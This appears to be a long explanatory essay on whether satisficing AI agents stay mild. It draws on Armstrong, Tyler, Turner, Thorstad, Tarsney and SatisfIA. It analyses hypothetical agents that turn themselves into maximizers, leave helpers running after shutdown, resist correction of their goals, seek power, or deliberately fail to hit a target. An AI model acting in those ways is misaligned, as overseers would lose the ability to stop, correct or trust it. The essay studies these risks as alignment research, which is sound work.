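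*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) draws on work by Wang and colleagues to describe another way self-improvement can go wrong. An agent that keeps expanding its own capacity to pursue its utility can become so much worse at learning that a finite amount of corrective data no longer generalizes. None of this refutes the inequality for ideal maximizers, but a real satisficer has to choose among the maximizers it can build.

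### Agents that already meet their threshold

Several commenters asked why a satisficer that expected to do well enough would bother to become a maximizer. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer meets the threshold, whereas staying a satisficer might not. He argued that if staying a satisficer were always enough, the agent would be content with that and would never get anything done.

This reply seems to confuse doing nothing with acting as a satisficer. If the agent in the running example always plays r = 0, it succeeds 37.5% of the time, so it has to do something to meet a threshold of 0.7. Ordinary regulation succeeds 75% of the time, which is enough. The agent needs to become a maximizer only if its threshold is higher than anything it can achieve as a satisficer. One participant thought that this would happen frequently. Another pointed out that an agent below its threshold could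 make the decisions a maximizer would make without rewriting itself. That would not protect its environment, however.

Where ordinary plans are good enough, whether the agent chooses the rewrite depends on how it picks among acceptable plans, and therefore on whether the rewrite really is simple. *Mild optimization* gives a reason to think the rewrite is often simple. At many points in an agent's reasoning, taking the highest-ranked solution is as easy as taking a random high-ranked one. This is plausible for an agent that has already ranked its options, but Simon's searcher never ranks them, so it would have to add a stage of comparison to become a maximizer.

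Another objection is that Armstrong created the problem by putting the satisficing outside the utility function. His agent has a maximizer's utility function and a separate threshold rule that restrains it. The objector compared this to modelling an honest man as someone who wants only money and obeys the law, but can suspend the law whenever he likes. If the utility function itself stopped rising at nine expected paperclips, the agent would gain nothing from becoming a paperclip maximizer.

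Armstrong answered that such an agent is a bounded-utility maximizer, and the two agreed that they were mostly arguing about words. Designers still have a problem wherever they put the limit. The agent may discard a limit outside its utility function, while putting the limit inside makes it a bounded-utility maximizer, which may use all the energy it can get to make sure of one pink car.

### The game show

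The commenter BruceyB described a case in which a satisficer can't meet its target if it stays as it is. Sally, whose target is 9 paperclips, appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns them down, the host offers her 10.

Before the toss, Sally considers what she would do after winning. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, because that meets her target. Her expected number of paperclips would then be (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would hold out for 10, which would raise the expected number to (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer.

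One could object that 10 paperclips also meet her target, so a satisficer might turn down the 9. But she would have to do so every time. If she turned them down half the time, her expected number would be 8.75. She could stay as she is if her target were 8.5 or less. If it were above 9, even becoming a maximizer would not be enough to meet it.

Sally's difficulty comes from applying her target to one decision at a time. Before the toss, she has to make up for the risk of getting only 8. Once she has won, she no longer counts that risk, so she settles too early. A commenter observed that a satisficer that chooses whole strategies doesn't have this difficulty. It adopts the strategy "turn down the nine if I win" at the start and keeps to it. An agent that follows updateless decision theory always works this way, since it carries out whatever strategy looked best before it learned anything.

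Armstrong did not find this comforting, because he concluded that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximizer in many situations. If it couldn't work out every strategy in advance, it might also make itself a maximizer as a precaution. Another commenter replied that the agent would still differ from a maximizer wherever several strategies met its target, because it could break the tie in its usual way. With a target of 8.5, for example, Sally could adopt either strategy. The agent has to behave exactly like a maximizer only if its target is so high that only the best strategy meets it.

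Sally could also make a smaller change. She could raise her target to 10 after winning the toss or add a rule against accepting the first prize, and either change would bring her expected number to 9. The case proves that a satisficer may be unable to keep its rule unchanged, but not that it has to become a maximizer.

The same structure can produce a more uniform environment. Suppose that a coin toss decides whether the agent in the running example can remove disturbances, and that removing them carries no penalty. If it loses, it can only respond to them, and its success rate is 75%. If it wins, it can raise that rate to 86% by removing disturbance 7, or to 100% by removing both 6 and 7. With a threshold of 85%, a satisficer that takes the first acceptable plan might stop after removing 7, for an average of about 80%. A maximizer would remove both, for an average of 87.5%. A satisficer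 that foresees this has to change its rule before the toss, and it then removes both disturbances if it wins.

### Building a maximizer instead of becoming one

Designers could try to prevent this by giving the agent no access to its own program, but it could still build another agent. A commenter on Armstrong's post considered this the real problem, because a simple and effective way to satisfice is often to build a helper that maximizes and gathers resources. The helper may continue unsupervised once the satisficer has what it needs.

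Tim Tyler's *Stopping Superintelligence* had already described this danger for machines that are supposed to stop at a set time, on request or at the end of a task. Such a machine may build other machines or subcontract its work. If its owners then tell it to turn itself off, they could still face "an army of its minions and hired help" that continue the original task.

Tyler also identified a dilemma about how far ahead such a machine should look. If it cares about the world after its own shutdown, it has a motive to leave helpers behind to manage that world. If it doesn't, it can postpone problems until after the shutdown. For example, a machine that places no value on anything after 2100 has no reason to stop its waste from causing damage in 2101.

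Tyler's remedies include a quiet period before shutdown, during which the machine gains utility only by refraining from its earlier work. This would give it a motive to call off its helpers and subcontractors. The machine would also treat any helpers it builds as parts of itself, so that switching it off includes switching them off, and people would inspect it regularly. Tyler thought such measures would make many of the dangers relatively easy to avoid, though he expected owners to be reluctant to turn off such useful machines.

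These remedies may work less well on satisficers than on maximizers, because a satisficer can ignore small penalties just as it ignores small gains. Suppose a satisficer with a threshold of 0.7 could build a helper that removes disturbances 6 and 7 and keeps running afterwards. If this plan is worth 1 and designers deduct 0.2 for any helper that is still running, the plan is worth 0.8 and remains acceptable. The deduction has to exceed 0.3 to rule the plan out. A maximizer would switch the helper off to avoid even a tiny deduction, provided that it lost nothing else by doing so.

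The helper doesn't have to be a maximizer either. Another commenter pointed out that a machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself would be extremely dangerous even if it were far from being a maximizer. Such a machine could fill a varied landscape with copies of one thing without comparing any plans.

### Reflective stability

Satisficers lack what decision theorists call *reflective stability*. The entry on reflective stability calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if, given the choice, it will build only successors that think similarly in that respect. A paperclip maximizer is stable in valuing only paperclips, because it tries to build only other paperclip maximizers.

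Reflective consistency is weaker than reflective stability. It requires only that an agent approve of building another agent that thinks as it does. According to *Mild optimization*, a satisficer is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because it would approve of building another satisficer but may be just as willing to build a maximizer.

Armstrong's *not all non maximisers become maximisers* denies satisficers even reflective consistency, because in some situations a satisficer will prefer to become a maximizer. The two verdicts are compatible if read as claims about different cases. Sally approves of remaining a satisficer if her target is 8.5, but not if it is 9.

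Yudkowsky treated stability as a requirement for building successors safely. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, his introduction to a paper on agents that reproduce their own way of deciding, says that for a bounded agent "maximization is impossible, satisficing is too weak". Arbital lists a third rule, meliorizing, which replaces the current policy only with one that has higher expected utility. Meliorizing has the same weakness as satisficing, because becoming a maximizer might count as an improvement.

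One way to add stability is to require that successors also have the desired property. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) does this for corrigibility, which means accepting changes to one's goal. It calls a goal recursively corrigible if the goal is corrigible and any agents that the goal creates an incentive to build also have recursively corrigible goals. A similar definition for satisficing would have to cover every agent that the satisficer's rule allows it to build, not just those it has an incentive to build, because a satisficer with enough good plans has no incentive to build a maximizer but is still allowed to.

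Deciding what counts as a successor is harder still. *Mild optimization* gives the example of someone who builds a thermostat, which forces part of the environment to have a particular temperature. If that doesn't count as extra optimization, an agent can add a great deal of optimization to the world without building a complete agent.

This matters for variety because a thermostat homogenizes on a small scale. It keeps a room that could be at any of twenty temperatures almost always at one. The weather outside still varies, but the room's temperature is part of the environment for anything that lives there. A rule against building maximizers would permit a million thermostats, each holding one more quantity constant.

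### Agents that do not become maximizers

The objector who wanted to put satisfaction inside the utility function also suggested an agent that succeeds only if its expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11. A maximizer would overshoot, so this agent would prefer not to become one. Armstrong later worked out designs of this kind.

*Not all non maximisers become maximisers* describes a "doubly bounded satisficer", which tries to keep its expected utility between a lower and an upper bound. Suppose it sees two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 and chooses one as its utility. Always choosing the higher number gives an average of 2/3, and choosing at random gives 1/2. An agent with a narrow range around 1/2 can therefore choose at random, while one with a narrow range around 2/3 has to behave like a maximizer.

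The agent can also follow rules that don't correspond to any natural utility function. In Armstrong's example, it takes the higher number if both are above 1/2 and otherwise chooses at random. He calculated the average as 19/48, but it is 25/48, or about 0.52, because the case where both numbers are above 1/2 is worth 5/6, not the 1/3 he used. His conclusion still holds if the agent's range lies around 25/48 instead.

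Armstrong's *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) generalizes the idea to agents that maximize f(E(U)), where the function f rises in some places and falls in others. In his main example, three actions give a utility of 0, 5 or 10, and the agent wants its expected utility to be between 4 and 6. Chance removes one action, and the agent chooses between the remaining two. It can decide in advance to take 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0. These choices average exactly 5, but they are circular, which an expected utility maximizer's preferences cannot be. Reversing any one of them would move the average by at least 5/3, which would put it outside the range. None of the six non-circular policies keeps the average within the range.

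The same framework explains why an ordinary satisficer can turn into a maximizer. The satisficer's f is a step function that rises from 0 to 1 at the threshold and stays there, so a policy with higher expected utility is always at least as acceptable as one with lower expected utility. The best policy is therefore acceptable whenever any policy is, but this is no longer guaranteed if there is also an upper bound on acceptable expected utility.

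These examples refute the claim that every agent that can modify itself becomes a maximizer of its original U, but they don't provide a safe design. If nothing is uncertain, the doubly bounded satisficer can turn itself into a maximizer of a different function, which is 1 when U is within the range and 0 otherwise. Armstrong told a commenter that the f(E(U)) design is "highly unstable" and will usually modify itself into something else.

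An upper bound doesn't protect the environment either. Suppose the agent in the running example has to keep its success rate between 0.7 and 0.8 and can remove disturbances without penalty. It can leave the world alone and succeed 75% of the time. It can also remove disturbances 6 and 7 and then fail on purpose a quarter of the time, which gives the same 75%. The deliberate failures lower its score but don't restore the two disturbances. Armstrong acknowledged that his design doesn't rule out this kind of policy, a random mixture of an extremely optimized policy and an inefficient one.

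### What the theorems on self-modification prove

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied whether a maximizer would keep its goal if it could change anything about itself. In their model, each action has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other chooses the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step. They compared three agents:

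- A hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then. It can do no better than to give itself a function that always returns the highest value, after which nothing in the world matters to its score.
- An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but assumes that its future actions will follow its current policy, whatever it does to itself. It is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself by accident.
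- A realistic agent uses its current utility function and correctly predicts how a modified version of itself would act. If it starts out optimal, every later version also acts optimally by the original utility function.

The result for realistic agents holds even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily. It applies only to situations the agent actually reaches, and it assumes that utility and beliefs don't depend on the modifications.

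Armstrong argues that a satisficer may become a maximizer. Everitt and colleagues did not study satisficers, but their theorem shows that this change is hard to undo, because a realistic maximizer won't turn into anything that does worse by U. If a satisficer has a 1% chance of making the change at each of 300 independent decisions, and never changes back, the chance that it is a maximizer by the end is about 95%. People may not be able to reverse the change either, because a realistic agent resists attempts to correct its utility function.

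In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) asked what happens if the agent doesn't optimize perfectly. Their ε-optimizer accepts any action whose expected discounted utility is within ε of the best available. It closely resembles a threshold satisficer, except that its threshold is a fixed distance below the best plan instead of at a fixed level.

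They proved that such an agent can get much worse over time. If γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step, and utility at each step is between 0 and 1, the expected loss from step t onwards, compared with keeping the original policy, can be as large as about:

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

The first term grows over time because the agent discounts later losses. A loss of δ that starts at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ today, so the agent will accept it if that product is no more than ε. The second term is the most utility there is to lose. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss starts at 0.01 out of a maximum of 10, reaches about 0.1 by step 23, and covers the entire 10 by step 67.

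By contrast, agents that optimize perfectly with slightly wrong beliefs, utility functions or discount rates do not get worse over time through self-modification. The decline shown for ε-optimizers is a worst case. Tětek and colleagues also assume that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time and that no human can correct it.

The decline is away from maximizing U, whereas Armstrong feared a change toward it. Both are possible because a satisficer accepts any successor that is good enough. This allows successors that do better than the original agent and, if the agent discounts the future, successors that eventually do much worse. A successor that does worse at U is not necessarily safer for the environment, since it may competently maximize something else.

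It is unclear how far these results carry over to current AI systems. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the results on goal preservation as conditional and limited to idealized agents. It treats as an open question whether goals and safeguards persist when systems based on language models repeatedly revise how they improve themselves.

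### From a maximizer to a uniform environment

Even if a satisficer becomes or builds a maximizer, the environment doesn't automatically lose variety. The maximizer must be able to reach the source of some disturbance, it must gain more from removing the disturbance than it loses, and it must have no better remedy. The running example shows how each condition can fail:

| What the new maximizer can do | Its best plan | Do disturbances 6 and 7 remain? |
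|---|---|---|
| Remove them at a cost of 0.1 | Remove them (0.9) | no |
| Remove them at a cost of 0.3 | Leave them alone (0.75) | yes |
| Remove them at a cost of 0.1, or acquire a third response at a cost of 0.05 | Acquire the response (0.95) | yes |
| Only respond to them | Leave them alone (0.75) | yes |

A satisficer with a threshold of 0.7 would approve of the maximizer in all four cases. It doesn't need to predict whether the maximizer will simplify the environment, because the plan is good enough either way.

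The general claim that maximizers seek power over their surroundings would not settle whether they homogenize them, since an agent can use power to acquire responses as well as to remove disturbances. In addition, Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems offered in support of the claim face five challenges.

The conditions seem more likely to hold if U has no upper bound, as in Armstrong's paperclip example. Once that satisficer drops its threshold, it has a reason to expand production indefinitely, and each expansion exposes it to new disturbances. A designer who relied on the threshold to limit the agent might not have thought to cap U.

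A helper is also more likely to reduce variety the longer it runs, especially if it outlives its task. Suppose it meets one new disturbance a year that it can't handle, and that removal is the best remedy in one case out of ten. After 22 years, there is a 90% chance that it has removed at least one disturbance. On average it will have removed about two of the 22, so some loss of variety is likely, but the environment may still be far from uniform.

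## Which acceptable plan a satisficer picks

A satisficer that never becomes or builds a maximizer still has to choose among the plans that meet its threshold, and its definition doesn't determine how. Armstrong came to think this was the real problem with satisficers. In a later post, *Satisficers' undefined behaviour*, he described an agent that can meet its target by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. The agent meets the target whether it only presses the button or first sends out a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese. A designer who wants a satisficer to do the minimum required, as people tend to imagine it does, has to specify that minimum and build it in.

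A satisficer's effect on variety depends on the rule it uses to pick among acceptable plans. It might take the first one it finds, the one that uses the fewest resources, one at random, or one that does well on some further criterion. The rule matters only if the threshold is low enough that at least one acceptable plan leaves the environment alone.

### The first plan or the cheapest

If an agent takes the first acceptable plan it finds, as Simon's searcher does, a designer could make it start with plans that leave the world as it is and consider larger changes only when smaller ones fail. This works only if the agent can tell which plans simplify the environment, even as a side effect.

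If the agent instead considers plans in random order, every acceptable plan is equally likely to come first. The agent then behaves exactly like one that lists all acceptable plans and picks one at random.

A satisficer that picks the acceptable plan requiring the least effort will usually leave the world alone, because removing a disturbance takes more effort than ignoring it. Turning the whole universe into one substance, for example, is certainly more work than pressing a button. But coping with a varied world takes repeated effort, so making it uniform may take less effort overall if it only has to be done once.

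Suppose the agent in the running example needs a sensor to see which disturbance has occurred. The sensor takes one unit of effort per round, and the agent must decide at the start whether to run it. Removing a disturbance takes ten units of effort, but only once. Effort doesn't affect utility, and the agent considers it only when choosing among acceptable plans. Without the sensor, the agent can do no better than give the same response every time, and r = 0 works only for disturbances 0, 1 and 2. To reach a threshold of 0.7 this way, it has to remove four of the other five disturbances. It then succeeds on three out of four, or 75%, the same rate as with the sensor.

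| Rounds | Effort with the sensor, all eight disturbances in place | Effort without the sensor, four disturbances removed | Cheapest acceptable plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 40 | leave the world alone |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | either |
| 100 | 100 | 40 | remove four disturbances |

In a long task, the satisficer removes half of the disturbances without succeeding any more often. An agent that maximized only its success rate would need to remove just two, disturbances 6 and 7, because it would run the sensor and respond to the rest. The satisficer removes twice as many so that it doesn't have to run the sensor.

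Trade-offs like this are common. For example, spraying a road verge with weedkiller takes less work than weeding around the wildflowers every summer. The more often an agent repeats a task, the more effort it saves by making its surroundings uniform first, and it counts only its own effort, not what other people lose. At 100 rounds, the agent's threshold leaves it indifferent between the two plans, but its tie-breaking rule makes it strictly prefer the simplifying one.

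### A random acceptable plan

Drawing an acceptable plan at random looks more neutral. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes random choice among adequate actions as a useful safety measure in itself, because a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. That is plausible if harmful actions are rare among the adequate ones. But plans that simplify the environment need not be rare, and a threshold can make them more common.

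Suppose an agent has 100 plans:

| | All plans | Acceptable plans |
|---|---|---|
| Simplify the environment | 20 | 16 |
| Leave it alone | 80 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | 40 |
| Share that simplify | 20% | 40% |

Simplifying makes a plan more likely to succeed, so the threshold excludes only 20% of the simplifying plans, compared with 70% of the others. The agent therefore simplifies 40% of the time, twice as often as it would if it drew from all 100 plans, even though it has no preference for simplifying.

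More generally, let *s* be the share of all plans that simplify, *a* the share of all plans that are acceptable, and *b* the share of simplifying plans that are acceptable. Then:

share of acceptable plans that simplify = *s* × *b*/*a*

The threshold multiplies the original share by *b*/*a*, which is 0.8/0.4 = 2 in the example. The factor is below 1 if simplifying makes plans less likely to be acceptable. If only four of the 20 simplifying plans were acceptable, along with 36 of the others, the agent would simplify 10% of the time.

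Since *b* can't exceed 1, the factor can't exceed 1/*a*. In the example this ceiling is 2.5, so the agent would simplify at most 50% of the time, even if all 20 simplifying plans were acceptable. Quantilizers have a similar ceiling of 1/*q*, but their designer chooses *q*, while *a* depends on the threshold, the available plans and the world.

The ceiling rules something out only when acceptable plans are more common than simplifying ones, so a demanding threshold can make it useless. If only five of the 100 plans are acceptable, the ceiling is 20 times the share of all plans that simplify. That share is 20%, so the ceiling is 400%, and all five acceptable plans may simplify. If one plan in 1,000 simplifies, the agent simplifies at most 0.25% of the time when 40% of plans are acceptable, but it may simplify every time when only one in 1,000 is acceptable.

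The running example shows how the share changes as the threshold rises. Suppose the agent can either leave the world alone or remove disturbances 6 and 7 without penalty. A plan consists of this choice and a response to each remaining disturbance. Of the 320 possible plans, 256 leave the world alone and 64 remove the two disturbances, so 20% simplify the world.

| Threshold | Acceptable plans that leave the world alone | Acceptable plans that remove 6 and 7 | Share that simplify | Highest share the ceiling allows |
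|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 | 64 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 88 | 42 | 32% | 49% |
| 0.6 | 28 | 22 | 44% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 4 | 7 | 64% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 7 | 100% | 100% |

At a threshold of 0.7, the agent removes both disturbances in almost two-thirds of cases, although it neither needs nor prefers to.

That figure depends on what counts as one plan. The four acceptable plans that leave the world alone differ only in how the agent responds to disturbances 6 and 7, where every response fails. If the agent counted those four as one plan, it would simplify seven times out of eight. If it first tossed a coin to decide whether to remove the disturbances, then picked at random among the acceptable plans that matched the result, it would simplify half the time. The designer therefore has to specify what the agent picks from for "pick at random" to be a complete rule.

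The agent's behavior also depends on whether it chooses a whole plan at random or chooses each action at random. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, compare the two to driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random. Suppose removing a disturbance takes ten particular actions in a row. An agent that chooses at random between two acceptable actions at each step has a 1 in 1,024 chance of completing all ten, whereas an agent that chooses at random between two whole plans, one of which removes the disturbance, will remove it half the time.

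### The retargetability theorem

The calculations above take the agent's utility function as given. Turner and Tadepalli asked what an agent would do under most of the utility functions it might have. One of their examples is a simplified version of the video game *Pac-Man* with three possible endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he ends up with either a cherry or an apple.

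Suppose the three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six ways to assign these values, and Turner and Tadepalli call the set of all six an *orbit*. Their satisficer has a threshold of 3, so two endings are always acceptable, and it chooses between them at random.

| Value of death | Number of assignments | Chance of survival | Chance of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100% | 0% |
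| 5 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 2 | 50% | 50% |

Two of the six assignments strictly favour survival, four are ties and none favours death. Turner and Tadepalli's caption gives the share that strictly favours survival as two-thirds for all four decision rules in their table. That is correct for a maximizer, but the share for this satisficer is one-third.

Their theorem concerns decision rules that are *retargetable* from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B. Here A contains only death, and B contains the cherry and the apple. A rule is retargetable if, whenever it favours A, some rearrangement of the utilities would make it favour B. Suppose n rearrangements always do this, and no two of them ever produce the same utility function, even when applied to different ones. Each utility function under which the rule favours A is then matched with n of its own under which it favours B, so in each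 orbit, excluding ties, the rule favours B under at least n times as many utility functions as it favours A. With n = 2, the maximizer just meets this bound, since it favours survival under four assignments and death under two. The satisficer also meets it, favouring survival under two assignments and death under none.

Turner and Tadepalli's Proposition A.11 applies this to a range of agents. It requires B to contain n copies of A, meaning that relabelling outcomes can turn A into n different parts of B. The relabelling must also leave the agent's full set of options unchanged. Under these conditions, the result holds for satisficers that choose uniformly among acceptable options, quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, agents that draw k options at random and take the best, and even agents that minimize utility. Another of their theorems covers every decision rule that depends only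 on the expected utilities of the options.

Settling for good enough doesn't produce the effect either, as other thresholds show:

| Threshold | Assignments that favour survival | Ties | Assignments that favour death | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |

With a threshold of 6, only the ending worth 10 is acceptable, so the satisficer acts as a maximizer. At every threshold, it survives two-thirds of the time when averaged over the orbit, which matches the share of endings that involve survival (two of three). It chooses the larger set more often only because that set is larger, so it doesn't have the kind of tendency that the agent with 100 plans had.

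A different selection rule can reverse the result. For example, a satisficer with a threshold of 3 that picks death whenever death is acceptable will die under four of the six assignments. The theorem doesn't apply to this agent, because its rule depends on the outcomes themselves as well as their utilities. This would be a poor rule for Pac-Man, but a similar rule could make an agent leave its environment alone whenever doing so is acceptable.

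An agent also has to be able to reach the outcomes in the larger set. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player explores a temple. The learning algorithm DQN can't find its way out of the first room, so no change of reward will make it leave. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms might stay in the first room for a key, but it would leave if someone swapped the key's reward with that of a sword in another room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be easier to retarget.

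### Larger sets of outcomes and the variety of the world

The theorem has little direct bearing on homogenizing, because a plan that simplifies the environment may leave the agent with either more or fewer possible outcomes. Suppose a valley has ten kinds of plant, and the agent can permanently remove any of them. If it leaves the valley alone at first, it can still end up with any of 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. If it starts by clearing all but one kind, the only two possible outcomes are that kind alone or bare ground. The other 1,022 combinations are 511 times as many, so counting outcomes strongly favours leaving the valley alone at first.

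Now suppose that clearing the valley gives the agent twelve building plots, and it can build on any combination of them. It can then produce 4,096 patterns of buildings, about four times the number of plant combinations, so counting now favours clearing the valley.

An agent that keeps its options open may only delay the loss of variety in the valley. If it waits until the last moment and then picks one of the 1,024 combinations at random, five of the ten kinds of plant will survive on average. All ten survive in only one combination.

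### Objections to counting

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines whether theorems of this kind support the fear that AIs will disempower humanity. He mainly targets an earlier theorem about maximizers by Turner and other colleagues, but he expects many of his objections to extend to later versions. He points out that an agent acts on the utility function it has, not on rearrangements of it. For example, someone who can either help an old lady across the street or rob her might value helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping these numbers on paper doesn't show that this person could easily have grown up with the opposite values. Similarly, an AI that learned its values in a reasonably well-chosen environment might not easily have ended up with the opposite ones.

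Thorstad also shows that the count of states is easy to manipulate. Suppose designers replace an AI's single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states that the AI can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most utility functions favour going there. If an AI would go, designers have an easy solution to the danger. But a sophisticated AI might see that these states are much the same and treat them like a single shutdown state, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

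Another objection is that a preference for keeping options open doesn't amount to a motive for disempowering people. Thorstad cites an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering humans may close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. In the valley example, homogenizing may also close off options.

The best reply to the first two objections avoids counting. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) measures power by the set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) that an agent can bring about. If situation X offers every lottery that situation Y offers and some others, an expected utility maximizer can do at least as well in X. If Y's lotteries all lie strictly inside X's set, any maximizer that isn't indifferent among all outcomes can do better in X and will choose it. This argument doesn't depend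 on rearranged utilities, and it doesn't favour Dreamland, because counting sheep doesn't let an agent bring about the outcomes available elsewhere.

Tarsney concedes that real choices will rarely if ever meet these conditions, since most actions close off some possibilities. The reply also fails for satisficers, because it assumes that the agent wants the better lottery. If both X and Y offer something good enough, a satisficer is indifferent between them. Any argument for expecting satisficers to choose the larger set then has to rely on counting, which Thorstad attacks.

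He objects to counting utility functions that the agent doesn't have. His objection doesn't cover counting the plans that an agent draws from, because their number affects what it does. If a satisficer draws at random from 1,000 acceptable ways to count sheep and ten other acceptable plans, it will count sheep 99% of the time. The objection also doesn't apply to the agent that simplifies in 40% of cases, because it does so with its own utility function. However, Dreamland also shows that such percentages depend on how finely one divides up the plans.

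### Whether simplifying increases power

In the running example, the agent can give itself any chance of success from 0 to 75% with all eight disturbances in place, and any chance from 0 to 100% without disturbances 6 and 7. If success is all that matters, removing those two gives the agent more power by Tarsney's definition.

That comparison assumes that the agent must remove the two disturbances now or not at all. If it can remove them later without losing anything by waiting, then waiting gives it at least as much power, because it can still do everything that immediate removal would allow. An agent that wants to keep its options open therefore has a reason to put off an irreversible simplification for as long as it can.

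The comparison changes again if the outcomes include whether 6 and 7 still exist. If the agent has to act now, each choice leads to outcomes that the other can't produce, so neither set of lotteries contains the other. Tarsney's looser measure of power allows relabeling outcomes before comparing the sets. By this measure, removal gives more power, and a maximizer with randomly generated utilities is at least as likely to remove the disturbances as to keep them.

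Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict behaviour in this way. His proof compares two abilities. With four outcomes, for example, the first is the ability to eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second is the ability to raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others at a sixth.

| Utility function | Expected utility from eliminating one outcome | Expected utility from boosting one outcome |
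|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the ability to eliminate the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please prefers the ability to boost the one good outcome, so we can't predict an agent's preference without knowing which kind it is. An agent with capped utility is easy to please if most outcomes reach its cap, so it gains more from eliminating failures, for example by removing disturbances. A satisficer with the first utility function and a threshold of 0.8 would accept either ability, but with a threshold of 0.9 it would have to eliminate the bad outcome.

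Tarsney thinks that power predicts behaviour better when an agent might be able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Most maximizers would have reason to seek that much power unless their prospects were already very good or the drawbacks were very large. A satisficer that already meets its threshold has no such reason. If it gained that much power anyway, it could keep the world varied or make it uniform, and its selection rule would still determine which.

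### Hitting a target and using the freedom left over

If many plans are good enough, designers can have the agent choose among them by safety criteria. SatisfIA, a volunteer research project led by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents for this purpose. Its agents try to make the expected total of some quantity equal to a target, called an aspiration. A satisficer that aims for at least the target could still maximize, but a SatisfIA agent would miss its target by doing so.

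An average can hide extreme behaviour. SatisfIA gives the example of an agent that has to restore the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level. It could do so by choosing at random, with the right probabilities, between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. The project's basic algorithm tries to avoid this by choosing intermediate actions:

- For each state and action, it calculates the lowest and highest totals that the agent could expect. The target has to lie between the lowest and highest for the starting state.
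- It gives each action a target of its own, as close to the current target as that action allows.
- It picks one action with a target no higher than the current one and another with a target no lower. It then chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that make their targets average out to the current one.
- After seeing the result, it adjusts the target to the range that is now possible, and repeats the process.

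SatisfIA proves that this meets the target on average if the agent's model of the world is correct. In one of its examples, an agent can walk to a market, which always works, or take public transport, which arrives too late one time in three. At the market, it can buy three or six apples. Suppose its target is four apples. It could walk and buy three apples two-thirds of the time and six otherwise. It could also take public transport and buy six apples whenever it arrives in time. Both plans average four apples, so the agent can use some other criterion to choose between them.

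Dima, Heitzig and colleagues extend the method to several quantities at once. The agent has to bring their expected totals into a set of acceptable combinations, such as ten pieces of fruit for no more than one euro each. A satisficer is a special case in which the acceptable range for a single quantity extends up to the highest total possible. As the algorithm updates this range, the upper end may fall below the highest total still possible. An agent that starts as a satisficer can therefore come to avoid maximizing in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would, which is the reverse of the change Armstrong feared. SatisfIA acknowledges that the agent might still get someone else to maximize, but leaves that problem aside for now.

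A satisficer can choose among acceptable plans using just a score for each plan's risk. SatisfIA suggests choosing each plan with a probability proportional to e^(−β × risk), which makes riskier plans less likely without ruling them out. In the example with 100 plans, suppose the 16 acceptable plans that simplify the environment have a risk score of 1 and the other 24 acceptable plans have a score of 0.

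| β | How often the agent simplifies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 3% |
| 5 | 0.4% |

With β = 1, the agent simplifies about as often as if it drew from all 100 plans, so the criterion roughly cancels the effect of the threshold. With higher values of β, the agent almost never simplifies. But the criterion works only if the risk score reflects the loss of variety.

SatisfIA cautions against making agents strictly minimize such scores, because the scores may be wrong. In one example, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest at most six a day. One score, meant to keep its targets moderate, made it harvest the maximum on each of the first two days. Another, meant to keep its daily harvest moderate, made it do nothing for four days and then rush. Both scores accounted for only the next step.

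### Do the proposed criteria protect variety?

Neither SatisfIA nor Dima and colleagues list a criterion designed to protect the variety of the world. SatisfIA promised more sophisticated criteria in its series of posts, but only one of the five posts listed in *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* has safety criteria in its title, and that post is about simple examples.

Some of the criteria could make an agent more likely to homogenize its environment. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that keep the variance of the total low. Suppose the agent in the running example has to average three successes in four rounds. If it leaves the world alone, it meets this target by succeeding 75% of the time, but it gets exactly three successes only 42% of the time. If it instead removes disturbances 6 and 7 and deliberately fails one round in four, it gets exactly three successes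 every time. A criterion that favours low variance would select the second plan over the first.

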